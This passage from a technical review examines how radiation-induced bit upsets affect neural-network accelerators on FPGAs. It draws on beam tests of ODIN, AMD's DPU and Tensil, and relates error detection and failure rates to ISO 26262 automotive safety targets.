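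These interrupts are very rare. One interrupt in six hours at ChipIr corresponds to about 0.1 FIT for the whole chip in New York, compared with about 1,100 FIT for ordinary block-RAM upsets in the same test. The estimate rests on a single event. The team had also stopped the block-RAM clocks, so a working accelerator might have more interrupts. Once ECC has removed the ordinary upsets, though, interrupts may cause a large share of the remaining failures.

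A checksum over a whole buffer can catch both kinds. The accelerator calculates it while loading the weights and recalculates it between images. If the results differ, the accelerator reloads the entire buffer. If the reload does not clear the fault, the memory's control circuitry may still be stuck, and the system has to reset the chip.

### A spiking network in a neutron beam

In a spiking neural network, neurons exchange brief pulses instead of numbers, and the stored weights are called synapses. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) tested ODIN, an open-source processor for such networks, at ChipIr. To study upsets in the data, they used a PolarFire chip, whose flash configuration cells resist upsets. They also triplicated the communication and control modules around ODIN. The network classified handwritten digits with about 82% accuracy.

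ODIN can keep learning while it runs, by strengthening or weakening synapses according to the pulses that pass through them. This makes upsets hard to count, because learning also changes the stored bits. The team therefore measured the upset rate with learning off. They found 492 flipped bits at a fluence of 1.18 × 10¹¹ neutrons per cm²:

492 ÷ (1.18 × 10¹¹ per cm²) = 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm²

The synaptic memory would have an upset rate of about 54 FIT in New York. The digit classifier used only ten neurons, so 10,240 of the 262,144 synaptic bits (3.9%) could affect its answers. The upset rate for those bits would be about 2 FIT.

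The result also casts doubt on the fluence that Cheng and colleagues report for their own PolarFire boards. ODIN's cross-section is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit. At that sensitivity, the RISC-V processor's 128 KB of memory would have a total upset cross-section of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ cm². Cheng and colleagues report a cross-section about 70 times higher for crashes alone. Their comparison between parts of the system is still useful, because all the parts were in the same beam.

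Nijsink and colleagues made 21 short runs with learning on and 21 with it off. Each run covered 6,000 images and took 20 to 22 minutes. Accuracy stayed stable in both groups, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a relevant bit flipped only about once every 20 minutes and each run therefore added only about one relevant upset.

They also made six long runs of 60,000 images, each lasting more than four hours. Accuracy collapsed abruptly in two of them. The team suspects faults outside the synaptic memory, because a dozen or so relevant bit flips per run might be expected to cause a gradual decline. All six runs had learning on because beam time was limited, so the test cannot show whether learning prevented other failures or contributed to these two.

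The evidence that learning helps comes from simulation. The team flipped synaptic bits at the rate measured in the beam and let the network learn once after each period of simulated exposure. With periods of 20 hours, learning made little difference. With periods of 120 hours, accuracy could fall early on with or without learning, but across 45 simulations the learning network tended to recover and finish with higher accuracy than the network that did not learn. The simulation included only synaptic upsets, so it could not reproduce the sudden collapses.

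The simulated exposure is also far greater than any vehicle would experience. At ChipIr's intensity, 120 hours correspond to about 17 million years at sea level or 35,000 years at 40,000 feet. A car or aircraft could reload its network's synapses long before upsets caused damage that learning would need to repair.

Nijsink and colleagues compare the cost of learning with that of triplicating the memory:

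| Version of ODIN | LUTs | Flip-flops | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62,000 | 53,000 | 36 KB |
| With learning | 75,000 | 59,000 | 36 KB |
| With tripled memory | 65,000 | 53,000 | 108 KB |

Learning needs 21% more LUTs and no extra memory, while triplication needs 5% more LUTs and three times the memory. The paper suggests that learning could replace triplication, since memory takes up most of the area in such chips. But with triplication, a vote corrects a flipped bit at the next read, whereas learning adjusts the network gradually and may not restore the original accuracy.

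The comparison also leaves out ECC, which would correct single flips immediately. Eight check bits for every 64 data bits would increase the memory from 36 to about 40.5 KB, and encoding and decoding might require extra logic. ECC is particularly useful if the network learns in operation, because reloading the original weights would erase what it had learned.

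## When an upset becomes a wrong answer

An upset matters to a vehicle only if it changes what the whole system does. The system includes the accelerator in the FPGA fabric, the processor that controls it, the operating system and the external memory, and it needs all of them to process each image. Most upsets have no visible effect. The rest either stop the system or leave it running with wrong results, which are much harder to notice than a stop.

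### Tolerable errors, critical errors and crashes

Suppose a network gives an image scores of 9.0 for "pedestrian", 6.5 for "cyclist" and 2.0 for "road sign". The highest score decides the predicted class. An upset can then have three visible outcomes:

| Outcome | What the system delivers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable error | Wrong scores, same class | "Pedestrian" falls to 7.0 |
| Critical error | Wrong scores, different class | "Pedestrian" falls to 6.0, so "cyclist" wins |
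| Crash | No result within the time limit | No scores arrive |

Tolerable and critical errors both count as silent data corruption if nothing raises an alarm, so a wrong score that is silent in a system without checks would be a detected error in one with a good checksum.

These definitions suit a network that only classifies the object in an image. A driver-assistance network also has to locate the object, and an error that shifts a pedestrian's reported position from the road to the pavement could be dangerous even if the class is still "pedestrian". Engineers must therefore define tolerable error separately for each application. In neutron tests of two programs that ran only on the XCZU9EG's processor, Agiakatsikas and colleagues classed all 51 wrong outputs of a camera-tracking program as tolerable, because the estimated path moved only slightly. They classed both wrong outputs of the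 other program, a weather calculation, as critical.

Crashes also vary in severity. The camera-tracking program crashed in 133 of 1,784 runs. One reset was enough after 94 of these crashes, but the other 39 required several resets or a power cycle.

### Why networks absorb many errors

There is good evidence that neural networks tolerate many errors in their data, but this doesn't show that they tolerate most hardware faults. Researchers often describe the networks as inherently resilient, and *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) suggests that their built-in redundancy might allow designers to use less hardened hardware.

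A wrong value changes the answer only if its effect persists through several later steps. Rounding, clipping and replacing negative values with zero remove some errors. Pooling removes others, because it often keeps only the largest of four neighbouring activations. If an upset changes an activation from 20 to 52 and its largest neighbour is 60, the pooled result is still 60. If the largest neighbour is 31, the result rises from 31 to 52 and the error passes to the next step.

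The next layer adds the wrong value to hundreds or thousands of other products, most of them correct. Several channels may also carry similar evidence, so the network can recognise a car by its windows even if the channel that responds to wheels is wrong. Jonckers and colleagues credit this kind of redundancy for LeNet's advantage over the simpler digit network in their register tests.

The predicted class depends only on which output score is highest. In the pedestrian example, an error has to change the gap between the top two scores by more than 2.5 to change the class. On a dark or blurred image the gap might be only 0.2, so the same fault could be tolerable on one image and critical on the next. Testing only on easy images will therefore overstate a network's resilience.

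*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) calculates the expected squared error in a network's output after bits flip in its parameters. Lower precision, bounded activations, sparse connections and fewer layers all reduce this error. Lower precision and bounded activations limit how large an error can become, while sparse connections limit how many values it reaches. But the analysis covers only flips in stored parameters, not damage to the circuit that uses them. ISIS Neutron and Muon Source's *Improving AI reliability for space and safety critical applications* quotes a warning that a hardware fault can spread to many operations, with a "highly unpredictable" effect on the output.

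An average error rate also doesn't show how long each fault lasts. Suppose upsets cause a camera network to misclassify 900 of a million images, giving an accuracy of 99.91%. If the errors are evenly spread, at 30 images per second one occurs every 37 seconds, and software that compares consecutive images can discard nearly all of them. If they all come from one lasting fault, the network is wrong for 30 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels more than 800 metres.

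Lasting faults also occur in accelerators other than FPGAs. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) describes tests that used electromagnetic pulses instead of particles on a small commercial vision processor. Some pulses had no measurable effect, and some caused minor silent errors. Others sharply reduced accuracy in every later inference until the operator reloaded the model, or made the device hang until a power cycle. Pulses are not a good guide to how often particles would cause these faults, but the results show that a single brief disturbance can leave an accelerator running with persistent errors.

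### ResNet-50 on a DPU in a neutron beam

Agiakatsikas and colleagues carried out the most detailed neutron test of a large commercial accelerator at ChipIr in May 2021. They ran the image classifier ResNet-50 under Linux on AMD's DPU in an XCZU9EG. The accelerator had no protection in the fabric, neither scrubbing nor block RAM error correction.

A script on the board classified images continuously and saved each result to a folder on a laptop outside the beam room. The laptop compared the results with the correct output and, according to the team's first paper, reset the board after a critical error, a missing result or a failed boot. Each run took 1.7 seconds, and each reboot and warm-up took 38 seconds.

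Neutrons caused an estimated 0.14 upsets per run in the DPU's essential configuration bits and about 0.55 in the block RAM it used, or about two upsets every three runs in total. The table gives the results from the longer 2023 paper. The last column multiplies the paper's cross-sections by the neutron flux in New York.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Rate in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,964 | 49.5% | – |
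| Tolerable error | 2,886 | 48.2% | 676 FIT |
| Critical error | 46 | 0.8% | 11 FIT |
| Crash | 89 | 1.5% | 21 FIT |
| Total | 5,985 | 100% | 708 FIT |

Half of the runs went wrong in some way, but fewer than one in a hundred gave the wrong class. To project these results to an aircraft at 40,000 feet, Agiakatsikas and colleagues assumed 500 times the sea-level flux:

all errors and crashes: 10⁹ ÷ (708 × 500) ≈ 2,800 hours ≈ 4 months

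critical errors and crashes only: 10⁹ ÷ (31.6 × 500) ≈ 63,300 hours ≈ 87 months

Ignoring tolerable errors therefore makes the mean time to failure about 22 times longer without any change to the hardware. These are months of continuous flight. An aircraft that spends 3,500 hours a year at this altitude would take about 18 years to accumulate 87 months. On the ground in New York, the same rates give about 160 years for all failures and 3,600 years for critical errors and crashes. (The paper's conclusion mistakenly attaches the 4-month figure to sea level.)

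The two papers on this test disagree about crashes and quantisation. The first reports 5,896 runs with no crashes and describes the model as neither compressed nor quantised. The second adds 89 crashed runs, exactly the difference between the two totals, and describes the model as quantised to eight bits, which must be right because the DPU calculates with eight-bit integers. The crashes missing from the first paper matter more, because they make up two-thirds of the failures in the 87-month projection, which would be about 254 months without them.

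Many of the crashes may have started outside the accelerator. The camera-tracking program, which used only the processor, had a crash cross-section of 1.03 × 10⁻⁹ cm², nearly two-thirds of the DPU system's 1.60 × 10⁻⁹ cm². The weather calculation had a much lower cross-section of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². Scrubbing the FPGA would not prevent crashes that begin in the processor or Linux. Memon and colleagues cite an earlier neutron test by Santini and colleagues in which running Linux raised the rate of functional interrupts without a comparable rise in silent corruption.

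The 2,886 tolerable errors probably came from a much smaller number of separate faults. According to the 2023 paper, the board was reset after tolerable errors as well as critical ones. But 2,886 reboots of 38 seconds each would have taken about 30 hours, and the whole session lasted little more than three. Most tolerable errors cannot have led to a reset, so one lasting configuration upset could have produced a long series of them, each counted separately. With fewer separate faults, the mean time to the first tolerable error at altitude should be longer than 4 months.

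The 87-month figure is less affected, because each critical error or crash ended in a reset. However, if only these 135 events led to resets, the resets were 44 runs apart on average, long enough for about six essential bits to flip. Some critical errors may have needed several faults at once, which would rarely happen in an aircraft, so in that respect the projection is pessimistic. But resetting after each critical error also kept the team from seeing how many more images the faulty accelerator would have misclassified.

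It is also unclear how busy the DPU was. At peak speed, it can do ResNet-50's multiply-accumulates in about 6 milliseconds. If each run classified one image, the DPU was idle for most of the 1.7 seconds, and many block-RAM upsets would have hit data it no longer needed. An accelerator that processes a continuous video stream would use more of its stored data and could have a higher error rate at the same flux.

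### Thirty-nine birds

In September 2026, Memon and colleagues published a proton test of the open-source Tensil accelerator that shows what can happen when an accelerator keeps running after a silent fault. They ran ResNet-20, a much smaller relative of ResNet-50, without scrubbing or other added protection. In each block of work, they reloaded the FPGA, ran a short memory test, and then made 100 classifications of images from the set of ten. The proton energy was 20, 40 or 58 MeV.

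The team recorded seven interruptions and two cases of corrupted output. Restarting a process ended two of the interruptions, and four needed a reboot or board reset. In the remaining one, the board repeatedly failed to boot while the beam was on, and it recovered only after the operators stopped the beam and switched the power off and on.

One corrupted output was the series of 39 consecutive "bird" answers, although none of the ten images showed a bird. The table lists what the monitors recorded during that series.

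| Monitor | What it checked | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Process status | Whether the program was running | Running, no errors |
| Output timing | Time between results | 23–24 milliseconds, as usual |
| Operating-system log | Errors reported by Linux | No related message |
| Memory test | 10 megabytes of external memory | Passed |
| Power sensors | Voltages and currents | Normal |
| Predicted class | Agreement with the correct label | 39 wrong answers |

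The last check existed only because this was an experiment. A normal installation of Tensil would have reported nothing unusual.

However, some of the normal readings are weak evidence. The memory test covered 0.5% of the external memory and finished before the classifications began. The power sensors took readings only before and after the 100 classifications, so they would have missed a brief disturbance in between. The process status and output timing cover the whole period, and they show that the accelerator can finish on schedule while producing wrong results.

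The answers rule out some explanations. The accelerator can't have been processing an old image, because none of the images showed a bird. Its output can't have frozen, because the last correct answer was "dog". The scores can't all have become zero, because the software would then have chosen the first class on its list, "airplane".

A corrupted constant in the last layer could explain the pattern. The accelerator uses 16-bit numbers with eight bits after the binary point, so the largest positive bit is worth 64. If that bit flipped from 0 to 1 in the constant that the network adds to the "bird" score, the score would rise by 64 for every image and could easily exceed all the others. A fault in the accelerator's arithmetic or instructions could have the same effect.

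The next block failed to start, as did the block after the other corrupted output. If the same fault caused both the wrong answers and the failed start, it survived a reload of the FPGA and the model. In that case, the fault must have been in something the reload does not refresh, such as the processor or the operating system, and not in the network's constants. The failed start may also have been a separate event, and the records don't contain enough information to tell.

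### Why the team could not locate the fault

Memon and colleagues used proton beams of two sizes. The narrow beam mainly covered the FPGA chip. The wide beam also covered the external memory, which had no error correction, and other circuits on the board. All nine events occurred in the wide beam, although it delivered only 45% of the protons counted in the analysis. This suggests that something outside the FPGA chip contributed to the failures.

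The comparison cannot show that the memory was responsible. The team ran all the narrow-beam tests first, so the board had already absorbed more radiation when the wide-beam tests began. The narrow beam was 25 millimetres across and the chip package was 19 millimetres across, so the beam may have reached the edge of the memory too. For interruptions at matching energies, the team calculated a 1.6% probability that chance alone would put every event in the wide beam. But that figure is based on three events, and other reasonable readings of the records raise it to as much as 46%.

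There is even less evidence about corrupted outputs. Two events in the wide beam give a system cross-section of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². The narrow beam produced no events, which gives an upper limit of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², so the true rates could be the same. The team did not read back the configuration memory or save the network's full scores, either of which might have narrowed the search.

### Why 39 wrong answers count as one event

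The statistics behind a cross-section assume that events are independent. The 39 bird answers almost certainly came from one lasting fault, so Memon and colleagues counted them as one event. They also counted the other case as one event, although its three wrong answers could have had up to three separate causes.

Counting all 42 wrong answers separately would raise the cross-section 21-fold, to 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ cm², and make it depend on the test schedule. In a block of 1,000 images without the scheduled reload, the same fault might have produced 939 wrong answers. The 39 wrong answers therefore show only that the fault lasted at least 0.9 seconds.

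The overall accuracy does not show this. The team had saved the predicted classes for 6,200 classifications, of which 42 were wrong. That is an accuracy of 99.3%, which is higher than many networks achieve without any radiation.

Different counting rules make published results hard to compare. Memon and colleagues cite a neutron test by Sabogal and colleagues that found 25 wrong outputs in 75,527 runs at a fluence of 3.49 × 10¹¹ neutrons per cm². This gives a cross-section of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ cm². The cross-section for wrong outputs in the DPU test was 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ cm², about 740 times as large. Sabogal and colleagues scrubbed part of their chip and had error correction on the external memory. The ratio does not measure how much this protection helped, because they also used a smaller chip and counted consecutive wrong outputs as one error.

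The Tensil rates are uncertain in other ways. The team launched 92 blocks but had class records for only 62, so other silent errors may have gone unnoticed. The records were least complete at the two higher energies, where both corrupted outputs occurred. Classification took up only 2.3 seconds of a typical 40-second block, while the fluence covers the whole block. An accelerator that classified images continuously might therefore produce more corrupted outputs for the same number of protons.

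### Flips in data and flips in hardware

Beam tests produce too few failures to compare many networks. The fault-injection study by Buccellato and colleagues covered fourteen networks on Kria KV260 boards. The table compares the overall result for the DPU's configuration memory with the results for software copies of the same networks. Each trial used 500 images.

| Fault | No effect | Only confidence changed | 1–50 images misclassified | More than 50 misclassified | Halt or crash |
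|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration bit | 86.07% | 0.28% | 5.92% | 6.61% | 1.12% |
| Weight, in software | 0.13% | 50.14% | 24.51% | 25.22% | 0% |
| Activation, in software | 22.76% | 58.02% | 12.68% | 6.54% | 0% |

In tests by Buccellato and colleagues, a weight flipped in software caused at least one misclassification in about 50% of trials, compared with 12.5% for a flipped configuration bit. They conclude that software tests underestimate the impact of faults, but this is true only of faults that have a visible effect. Nearly all such faults in the configuration memory caused a misclassification, a halt or a crash.

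The share of all flips that cause a failure is the figure to use in estimating a failure rate. The share of visible faults that are serious is more useful for deciding how to react when a fault becomes visible. By that measure, a visible configuration fault calls for immediate repair.

The software results probably exaggerate the harm from flipped weights in a real DPU, because the software copies used floating-point weights. The activation test was also more severe than a single upset, because it held one bit of a layer's output at 1 throughout the inference. That is closer to a broken wire than to a flipped bit in block RAM.

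The team tested all fourteen networks with the same 5,000 configuration faults. This makes the comparison between networks fair, but the 70,000 trials cover only 5,000 different bits. Reusing the faults may also partly explain why the networks failed in such similar ways, since they all ran on the same broken circuits.

The DPU looks much more fragile under fault injection than in the neutron beam because the two tests measure different things. In the beam, the estimated upset rate implies about 4,100 upsets during the runs, of which only 46 led to critical errors. Fault injection counts a flip as harmful if it changes the class of even one image in 500. For a single random image, the results imply that a configuration flip has between a 0.7% and a 7% chance of changing the class, depending on how many images each fault affected.

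In the beam, about 840 of the 4,100 upsets were in essential configuration bits. If they caused all 46 critical errors, about 5% of these upsets changed a class. Upsets during reboots would lower this figure somewhat. The beam result is broadly consistent with that of Buccellato and colleagues, but the comparison is rough because they also flipped non-essential bits and each fault in the beam could affect many runs. The low overall share of critical errors in the beam is weak evidence that the network tolerates damage to its circuit, because most of the upsets were in block RAM, where the DPU often overwrites the data before a flip can do harm.

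### What different checks can detect

A watchdog is a timer that raises an alarm if a program stops sending regular signals. A known-answer check runs a stored test image through the accelerator and compares the result with the correct output. The table compares these two checks with the top-class accuracy that many tests report.

| Failure | Top-class accuracy | Watchdog | Known-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
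| Crash or hang | Only if missing results count as errors | Yes | Yes, with a time limit |
| Lasting fault that changes classes | Yes, but not its duration | No | Yes, if it affects the test image |
| Lasting fault that changes only scores | No | No | Yes, if it compares all the scores |
| Single wrong class | Yes | No | Only if it occurs during the check |

Top-class accuracy is useful in a laboratory, but it can't serve as a monitor on the road because a car has no correct labels for its camera images. It also doesn't reveal tolerable errors, which change the output but not the top class. In the DPU test, a checker that looked only at the class would have missed 98% of the wrong outputs.

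A watchdog on the Tensil board could have detected all seven interruptions but neither of the two corrupted outputs. A watchdog works better if the accelerator has its own time limit. Tensil's driver waits indefinitely for a result, so the team could not distinguish a stalled accelerator from a failure in Linux. With a time limit, the software could try resetting the accelerator before rebooting the whole system.

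Time limits also miss corrupted transfers between the processor and the accelerator. In the delay faults Darvishi describes, a configuration upset slows a wire, which can corrupt a value even though its transfer completes normally. If two copies of an accelerator share a connection to the processor, both can receive the same wrong data, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

A known-answer check is the best of the three at finding lasting faults. At 30 images per second, one test image per second would use about 3% of the accelerator's time and could reveal a fault within about a second. On the Tensil board, a test image after every ten classifications would probably have limited the series of wrong "bird" answers to ten at most. The stored image and the expected output also need protection, because an upset in either could cause a false alarm.

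The main weakness of this check is that a fault may not change the test image's class. If a fault changes the class of 10% of images, one random test image has only a 10% chance of revealing it, and it takes 22 different images to reach 90%. Comparing all the scores makes the check much more sensitive. The DPU's integer arithmetic should give exactly the same scores for the same image every time, so any difference indicates a fault. The beam test produced 63 tolerable errors for every critical one, which suggests that comparing scores would often reveal a damaged circuit before it changed a class. Designers can leave tolerable errors out of the failure rate, but they should still treat them as a sign that the circuit may be damaged.

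Memon and colleagues suggest two additional checks that use fewer resources. Software can count how often each class appears, which would have flagged the first "bird" because that class was absent from the test set. This would be less reliable on a real road, where any class might appear, but a long series of identical answers to changing images would still be suspicious. Checksums of the network's constants in external memory would detect corruption there without running an image through the network. The team did not test any of these checks in the beam.

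After a failed check, the system has to restore whatever may be corrupted. Memon and colleagues recommend reloading the model or the FPGA configuration first, and moving to a reboot or power cycle only if the fault returns. On their board, reloading both restores the accelerator's circuit, its block RAM and the network's constants, but not Linux or the rest of the external memory. A reboot also restarts Linux, and a power cycle resets the most. They based this sequence on what each step rewrites and did not compare recovery methods experimentally. Booting Linux took about a minute on the Tensil board, so a moving vehicle would need a safe way to operate without the network during a reboot.

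## What ISO 26262 requires in road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the functional safety of electronics in production road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electronic systems, including malfunctions that can result from an upset in an accelerator. It sets targets for how often random hardware failures may make a vehicle function dangerous, with stricter targets for more dangerous failures, but it doesn't limit the number of upsets.

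### From a hazard to a hardware requirement

The process starts with an item, the standard's word for a vehicle function, such as automatic emergency braking, together with the systems that provide it. The development team lists the ways the item could cause harm and rates each one for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure is how often the car is in situations where the harm could occur, and a high controllability number means people can rarely avoid the harm.

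The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). If none of them is zero, their sum gives the same result as the standard's table. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose the network mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and the car brakes hard on a clear motorway. A collision from behind could kill someone (S3), motorway driving is common (E4), and the driver behind can usually but not always react in time (C2). The three class numbers add up to 9, so the hazard is ASIL C. Failing to brake for a real pedestrian may get a lower rating in a driver-assistance system, because the driver is still expected to brake.

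Each hazard leads to a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard when there is no obstacle ahead." Engineers break the goal down into technical requirements and assign them to hardware or software. For example, the hardware might have to detect a stalled AI accelerator within 50 milliseconds and block its braking requests.

Part 5 of the standard (ISO, 2018) covers hardware development. A hardware element must meet the highest ASIL of any requirement assigned to it. If one FPGA runs both an ASIL C pedestrian detector and a parking display, the display logic must also meet ASIL C unless the designers show that it cannot interfere with the detector.

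### Upsets as random hardware faults

ISO 26262 distinguishes systematic faults, such as a design mistake present in every car, from random hardware faults, which occur unpredictably in individual chips. An upset is a random hardware fault, and it counts as transient because it does not damage the memory cell. However, an upset in configuration memory can affect every image the accelerator processes until something rewrites the bit.

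Part 5 excludes hazards from "radiation", fire and toxicity from its scope unless a malfunction directly causes them. This exclusion concerns radiation that harms people, so a braking system malfunction caused by a particle is within the scope.

The requirements explicitly cover FPGAs. Part 5 requires hardware to have safety mechanisms for transient faults when these faults are relevant, for instance because of the technology used. A developer using an SRAM-based FPGA with an upset rate of hundreds of FIT would need a very good argument to leave these mechanisms out.

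Part 11, also from ISO (2018), applies the standard to semiconductors. It has a section on programmable logic that covers failure modes and safety mechanisms, and an annex with a numerical example. Part 11 is purely informative, so a company can comply with the standard in other ways.

Under ISO 26262, engineers can generally claim a safety mechanism's coverage only for the faults it addresses. In the DPU design, upsets occur at about 296 FIT in essential configuration bits and about 290 FIT in block RAM. If error-correcting code caught 99% of the block-RAM upsets, engineers could claim only 49% coverage for the two memories together.

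Part 11 also allows engineers without detailed data to divide a failure rate evenly among the possible failure modes or use expert judgement, but they should then test how much the result depends on that choice. Dividing the rate evenly would be a poor choice for the DPU because misclassifications were about eleven times as common as halts and crashes in the fault-injection tests by Buccellato and colleagues.

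The 2018 edition is still in force, although ISO has listed it for revision since July 2024. According to ISO, a draft of the new Part 5 went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026, so voting runs until early January 2027. *ISO/WD 26262-11*, from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of work on the semiconductor guidance to October 2024. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety company UL expected the new edition to be published in 2027 at the earliest.

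### The metrics and their targets

The standard's metrics depend on what each fault can do. A single-point fault can violate a safety goal by itself and occurs in an element that no safety mechanism covers. If a mechanism covers the element, the dangerous faults it misses are residual faults. For example, if a watchdog catches 99% of accelerator hangs, the other 1% are residual.

A multiple-point fault is dangerous only in combination with another fault. For example, an upset that disables the watchdog does no harm while the accelerator works. It becomes a latent fault if no mechanism detects it and the driver doesn't notice it within a set time, according to Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*.

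Diagnostic coverage is the share of an element's failure rate that a safety mechanism detects or controls. Two further percentages describe the hardware as a whole:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) ÷ total rate

latent-fault metric = 1 − latent rate ÷ (total rate − single-point rate − residual rate)

The rates include only safety-related hardware. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* notes that the single-point fault metric treats multiple-point faults as safe. This is probably why the standard has a separate metric for latent faults.

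The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) measures how often dangerous failures occur, which the other two metrics don't show because they are ratios. It is the average probability per hour, over the vehicle's operating life, that random hardware failures violate a safety goal. A PMHF of 10⁻⁸ per hour equals 10 FIT.

| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% (recommended) | at least 97% | at least 99% |
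| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% (recommended) | at least 80% (recommended) | at least 90% |
| PMHF | below 100 FIT (recommended) | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

ASIL A has no numerical targets. The targets for the other ASILs are requirements, except where the standard puts the ASIL letter in brackets to mark a recommendation.

PMHF is one of two methods the standard permits, according to the chipmaker Infineon. The other is to assess each cause of a safety-goal violation separately. Engineers often calculate PMHF with a fault tree, which combines component faults through AND and OR gates. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, an *In Compliance Magazine* article, describes this approach.

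A million cars running at once, each with a PMHF of 10 FIT, would together have one safety goal violation every 100 hours on average. Not every violation would cause an accident.

### Testing the DPU against the ASIL D target

The neutron test of ResNet-50 on AMD's DPU provides measured rates to compare with these targets. Using the cross-sections from Agiakatsikas and colleagues and the New York flux:

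critical errors: 8.29 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² × 13 per cm² per hour × 10⁹ hours = 10.8 FIT

crashes: 1.60 × 10⁻⁹ cm² × 13 per cm² per hour × 10⁹ hours = 20.8 FIT

If every such event violated an ASIL D safety goal, the unprotected system would have 31.6 FIT, more than three times the limit for the entire item. The next table shows the failure rate that would remain with different safety mechanisms, using assumed coverage values. ISO 26262 uses 60%, 90% and 99% as its low, medium and high levels of diagnostic coverage.

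| Assumed protection | Critical errors | Crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 FIT | 20.8 FIT | 31.6 FIT |
| Watchdog catches 99% of crashes | 10.8 FIT | 0.2 FIT | 11.0 FIT |
| Same watchdog, and output check catches 60% of critical errors | 4.3 FIT | 0.2 FIT | 4.5 FIT |
| Same watchdog, and output check catches 90% | 1.1 FIT | 0.2 FIT | 1.3 FIT |
| Same watchdog, and output check catches 99% | 0.1 FIT | 0.2 FIT | 0.3 FIT |

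Crashes are twice as common as critical errors but much easier to detect, so the result depends mainly on the output check. A total of 4.5 FIT may still be too high, because the 10 FIT also has to cover the camera, power supply, brake controller and any other hardware that could violate the same goal. AMD advises designers to give each component its own FIT budget. If the accelerator system received a tenth of the 10 FIT, or 1 FIT, the output check would have to catch about 93% of critical errors.

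The single-point fault metric is easier to meet. Without any protection, and with tolerable errors counted as safe faults, it would be:

1 − 31.6 ÷ 708 = 95.5%

This is above the target for ASIL B but below those for C and D. The figure is rough because one lasting fault can produce many tolerable errors. The 135 critical errors and crashes are 3.3% of the estimated 4,100 upsets, which gives a similar figure of 96.7%. With the 99% watchdog and an output check that catches 90% of critical errors, 1.3 FIT remains and the first calculation gives 99.8%, which meets the ASIL D target. The metric is high partly because so many upsets are harmless, so the FIT limit is the more useful test for an accelerator.

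### Limits of the DPU example

The beam result is too uncertain to show whether the unprotected critical-error rate is above or below 10 FIT. The 95% confidence interval for the cross-section corresponds to 7.9–14.4 FIT, and the interval for crashes corresponds to 16–26 FIT.

Some test conditions made the rates higher than they would be in a car. Scrubbing and block-RAM error correction were off, and faults could build up between resets much faster than they would on the road. Other conditions may have made the rates too low. The DPU was probably idle for most of each run, whereas a camera would keep it busier. ResNet-50 only classifies images, so the rates also leave out errors in an object's position, which could violate a safety goal even when the class is right.

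The calculation also covers only fast neutrons. For 16 nm block RAM, AMD lists 4.7 FIT per megabit from thermal neutrons and 7 from alpha particles. Together, these nearly equal the 13 FIT per megabit from fast neutrons. For configuration memory, they add less than 0.5 FIT per megabit. Permanent hardware failures also count toward the same budget. In Denver, where the higher altitude makes the neutron flux nearly four times as high as in New York, critical errors alone would reach about 40 FIT.

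However, a misclassified image does not by itself violate a safety goal, because braking software may require a pedestrian to appear in several consecutive images or on the radar as well. ISO 26262 allows engineers to take such masking into account if they can justify it. Part 11 gives the example of an analogue-to-digital converter that has no diagnostic coverage as a separate component but gains some when software in the finished system checks its readings for consistency.

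If one critical error in ten led to unwanted braking, the 10.8 FIT would fall to about 1.1 FIT before any output check. Engineers could not simply multiply this by the check's 10% miss rate, because the most dangerous faults persist and give consistent wrong answers, and an output check may miss a larger share of these than of other faults.

### Reacting in time

The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system has to detect the fault and reach a safe state within this interval. Designers may include a slower mechanism, but under Part 5 it does not count towards the metrics.

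The interval depends on the vehicle and the hazard. Suppose a hazard analysis allows 300 milliseconds before unwanted hard braking becomes dangerous, and cancelling the braking takes 100 milliseconds. The system then has 200 milliseconds to detect the fault:

| Mechanism | Detection time | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit on each result | 50 ms, if the designer sets it so | Yes |
| AMD's on-chip scrubber on the XCZU9EG | about 35 ms, estimated | Probably |
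| AMD's on-chip scrubber on an Artix-7 chip | up to 150 ms, including repair | Yes, for the faults it can repair |
| Known-answer check once per second | up to about 1 second | No |
| External scrubber on the XCZU9EG | up to 9 seconds | No |

The 35-millisecond figure is an average based on the scrubber's estimated repair rate, not a measured detection time. A safety analysis needs the longest possible detection time for the actual chip and clock speed.

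AMD's *Error Correction Latency* (2026) gives 44 microseconds for repairing a correctable error on a single-die UltraScale+ chip once the scrubber has found it. The 35-millisecond total in AMD's *Solution Latency* (2025) also includes detecting and classifying the error, and nearly all of that time must be spent searching the memory.

A known-answer check would meet the deadline if it ran more often. Running it after every five camera images would reveal a fault within about 170 to 200 milliseconds, provided the fault affects the test image. This would use about 20% of the accelerator's time at full load.

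Scrubbing repairs the circuit, but the accelerator may already have sent out a wrong result. The braking software could guard against this by waiting until five consecutive images show a pedestrian. A fault repaired within 35 milliseconds usually affects only one or two images, too few to trigger braking. But the car would also react to a real pedestrian four images (133 milliseconds) later, and at 50 km/h it would travel almost two metres during that delay.

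The system can take longer than the 300 milliseconds to finish its repairs if it reaches a safe state within that time. A driver-assistance system can turn off automatic braking, warn the driver and then take 15 seconds to reload the FPGA. A self-driving car has no attentive driver to take over, so it needs a second system that can keep it safe during the reload.

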